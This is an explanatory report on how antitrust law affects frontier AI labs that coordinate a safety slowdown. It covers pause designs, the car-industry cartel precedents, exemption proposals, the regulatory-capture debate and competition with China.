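Felstead sees some merit in treating frontier AI differently, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned a group of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One of them answers this kind of argument by warning that if courts or agencies accept safety as a reason to suppress competition, they will have to consider many other social goals too, without the authority or expertise to do so.

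The risk also depends on how the labs design a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and notify the other labs, which then pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger. Felstead's assessment of three versions runs roughly as follows:

| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk | Reason |
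|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low | The labs have not agreed on anything |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Intermediate | One lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
| The labs sign an agreement with one another | High | Rivals promise one another to limit output |

A pause is more likely to hold if the labs make firm commitments, notify one another, allow checks and punish any lab that breaks away. But these measures would also increase the labs' legal risk, because they would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

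### Two warnings from the car industry

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution-control equipment. Since the mid-1950s, the companies had shared their patents on it free of charge, supposedly to spread clean technology faster. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and to install it only on dates acceptable to all of them.

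According to the complaint, the companies had agreed to say they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. When California approved devices from outside suppliers in 1964, the companies found that they could fit controls to the 1966 models. They settled before trial later in 1969, without admitting wrongdoing, and accepted a ban on jointly holding back pollution controls.

Sharing the patents removed the car makers' reward for inventing something first, much as publishing every capability finding would for the labs in Gan's model. But the car makers' agreement slowed work that protected the public, whereas publishing AI findings would slow the dangerous work.

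The European case concerned diesel cars. Manufacturers can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue, and a car with a larger tank can clean more exhaust between refills. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group discussed tank sizes and average AdBlue consumption. The European Commission concluded in July 2021 that they had agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although the technology would have allowed it. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

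This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, with no price fixing or dividing up of customers. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and joint work on dosing software. European law matters for American labs because they sell their models in Europe, where an exemption from Congress would not protect them.

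In both cases, the authorities accused companies of delaying equipment that would have reduced harm to outsiders. An agreement between AI labs to hold back dangerous capabilities would have the opposite purpose, but the same meetings could produce either kind of agreement. Labs might agree to run a minimum set of tests. If they also agreed not to run more, because thorough testing by one lab makes the others look careless, they would be doing what the German car makers did. One of the Chamber's contributors opposes a general exemption partly because industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

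### What companies may do

A company may lawfully slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, though one lab's restraint does little to reduce the overall danger. It should be careful how it encourages others to follow. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using an investor call to invite its only rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled. An essay on avoiding catastrophe is very different from a proposal to end a price war, but a proposal is not lawful just because it is public.

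Labs may also share many kinds of safety information. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to do so. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists other forms of cooperation, such as testing one another's models, reporting accidents and sharing computing power for safety work. Explaining how a user tricked a model into ignoring its safeguards is fairly safe legally, but revealing the date and size of the next training run is much riskier, because rivals could use the information to coordinate their releases. Labs would need this kind of information to verify a slowdown. An outside evaluator could keep the details confidential and report only whether each lab had stayed within a limit.

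Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. This was the most popular approach among the Chamber's contributors, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. However, a reply can take months, and a letter does not stop customers or states from suing.

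The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them. Felstead reports that several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. New guidelines could explain when courts should judge a pause by the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright, although courts would not have to follow them. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks the need for new protection is easy to overstate, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves the labs more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

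Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. It has already reduced the antitrust risk for joint research ventures that notify the government, which are judged under the rule of reason and are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. But that law generally does not protect agreements that stop members from doing other research, so it would not cover a pause. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July 2026 bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let labs share information about threats. *Exclusive: Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill. Permission to share threat information would still not allow labs to agree on how fast to train their models.

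The legally simplest way to slow down is a law that limits every frontier developer. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors, so Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of development to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Companies may lawfully lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that antitrust law does not forbid joint lobbying, even by railroads that wanted to hurt the trucking industry.

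The government has already delayed individual models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays required no agreement between the companies, but each applied to only one company's models, so it gave that company no assurance that its rivals would slow down too.

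### Protecting the public or the leaders?

One argument for legally protecting safety cooperation is that fear of a lawsuit can stop useful work even if the labs would win in court (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Anthropic asked regulators for guidance as early as 2024, long before the public debate about a slowdown. In September 2026, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the labs did not need to wait for an exemption to start reassuring the public about safety, which suggests that the law was not the only obstacle.

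Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks to use until the government provides real leadership. The Trump administration, which opposes new AI regulation, also dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article reports that the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Such an exemption would go well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver.

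The broader accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Critics note that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. In a newsletter summarising the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because banks listen to supervisors who can call on the government to punish them.

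Anthropic answers that the rules it supports apply mainly to the largest developers. California's AI safety law, for example, places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A speed limit on only the most advanced models would also give smaller companies time to catch up. According to an article in Lawfare, startups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them the burden. A small company may have to meet the same standards if its customers or investors insist on them.

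A speed limit on the leading AI labs could benefit them even if it placed no burden on smaller companies. Suppose three labs each earn 30 a year before research costs and spend 25 on research to compete with one another. If the limit halves that spending and they keep their customers, each lab's profit rises from 5 to 17.5. This gain would disappear if challengers caught up and forced prices down. So a frontier-only limit would protect the leaders mainly from competition with one another, and perhaps only for a while.

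Companies' self-interest in the rule does not make it a bad one. DuPont also expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and those limits protected the ozone layer. The details of the rule matter more than the motives of the companies that support it. The leading companies would find it harder to use a speed limit to protect themselves from competition if outside experts set the thresholds, if new companies did not need the leaders' approval, and if the limit expired unless the government renewed it.

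Sacks proposed a simpler test on 12 September, when he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's delay partly meets this challenge. But the test is too strict, because even a lab that sincerely wants a common slowdown may refuse to slow down first.

### If China does not slow down

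Sacks and others also argue that a slowdown would let Chinese developers catch up. Berkowitz reports that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart in September. Later that month, Trump said the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but Trump said he didn't want to cooperate too closely while the United States was ahead.

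Amodei accepts much of this argument. He wrote in September that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. In November, he said that lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Yet he had hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research, which is longer than the lead would usually allow. To get that much time, the United States would have to widen its lead, for example through the chip export limits he supports, or persuade China to slow down too.

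The AI Futures Project thinks even a two-year slowdown would be too short. In the group's reply to Amodei, Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

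Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the public would have to wait for its benefits. He also believes that careful developers can make the risk very small, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. He and the AI Futures Project therefore disagree about how long the safety work will take as well as about China. An American pause could reveal whether China would pause too, but if China didn't, the United States would have given up part of its lead.
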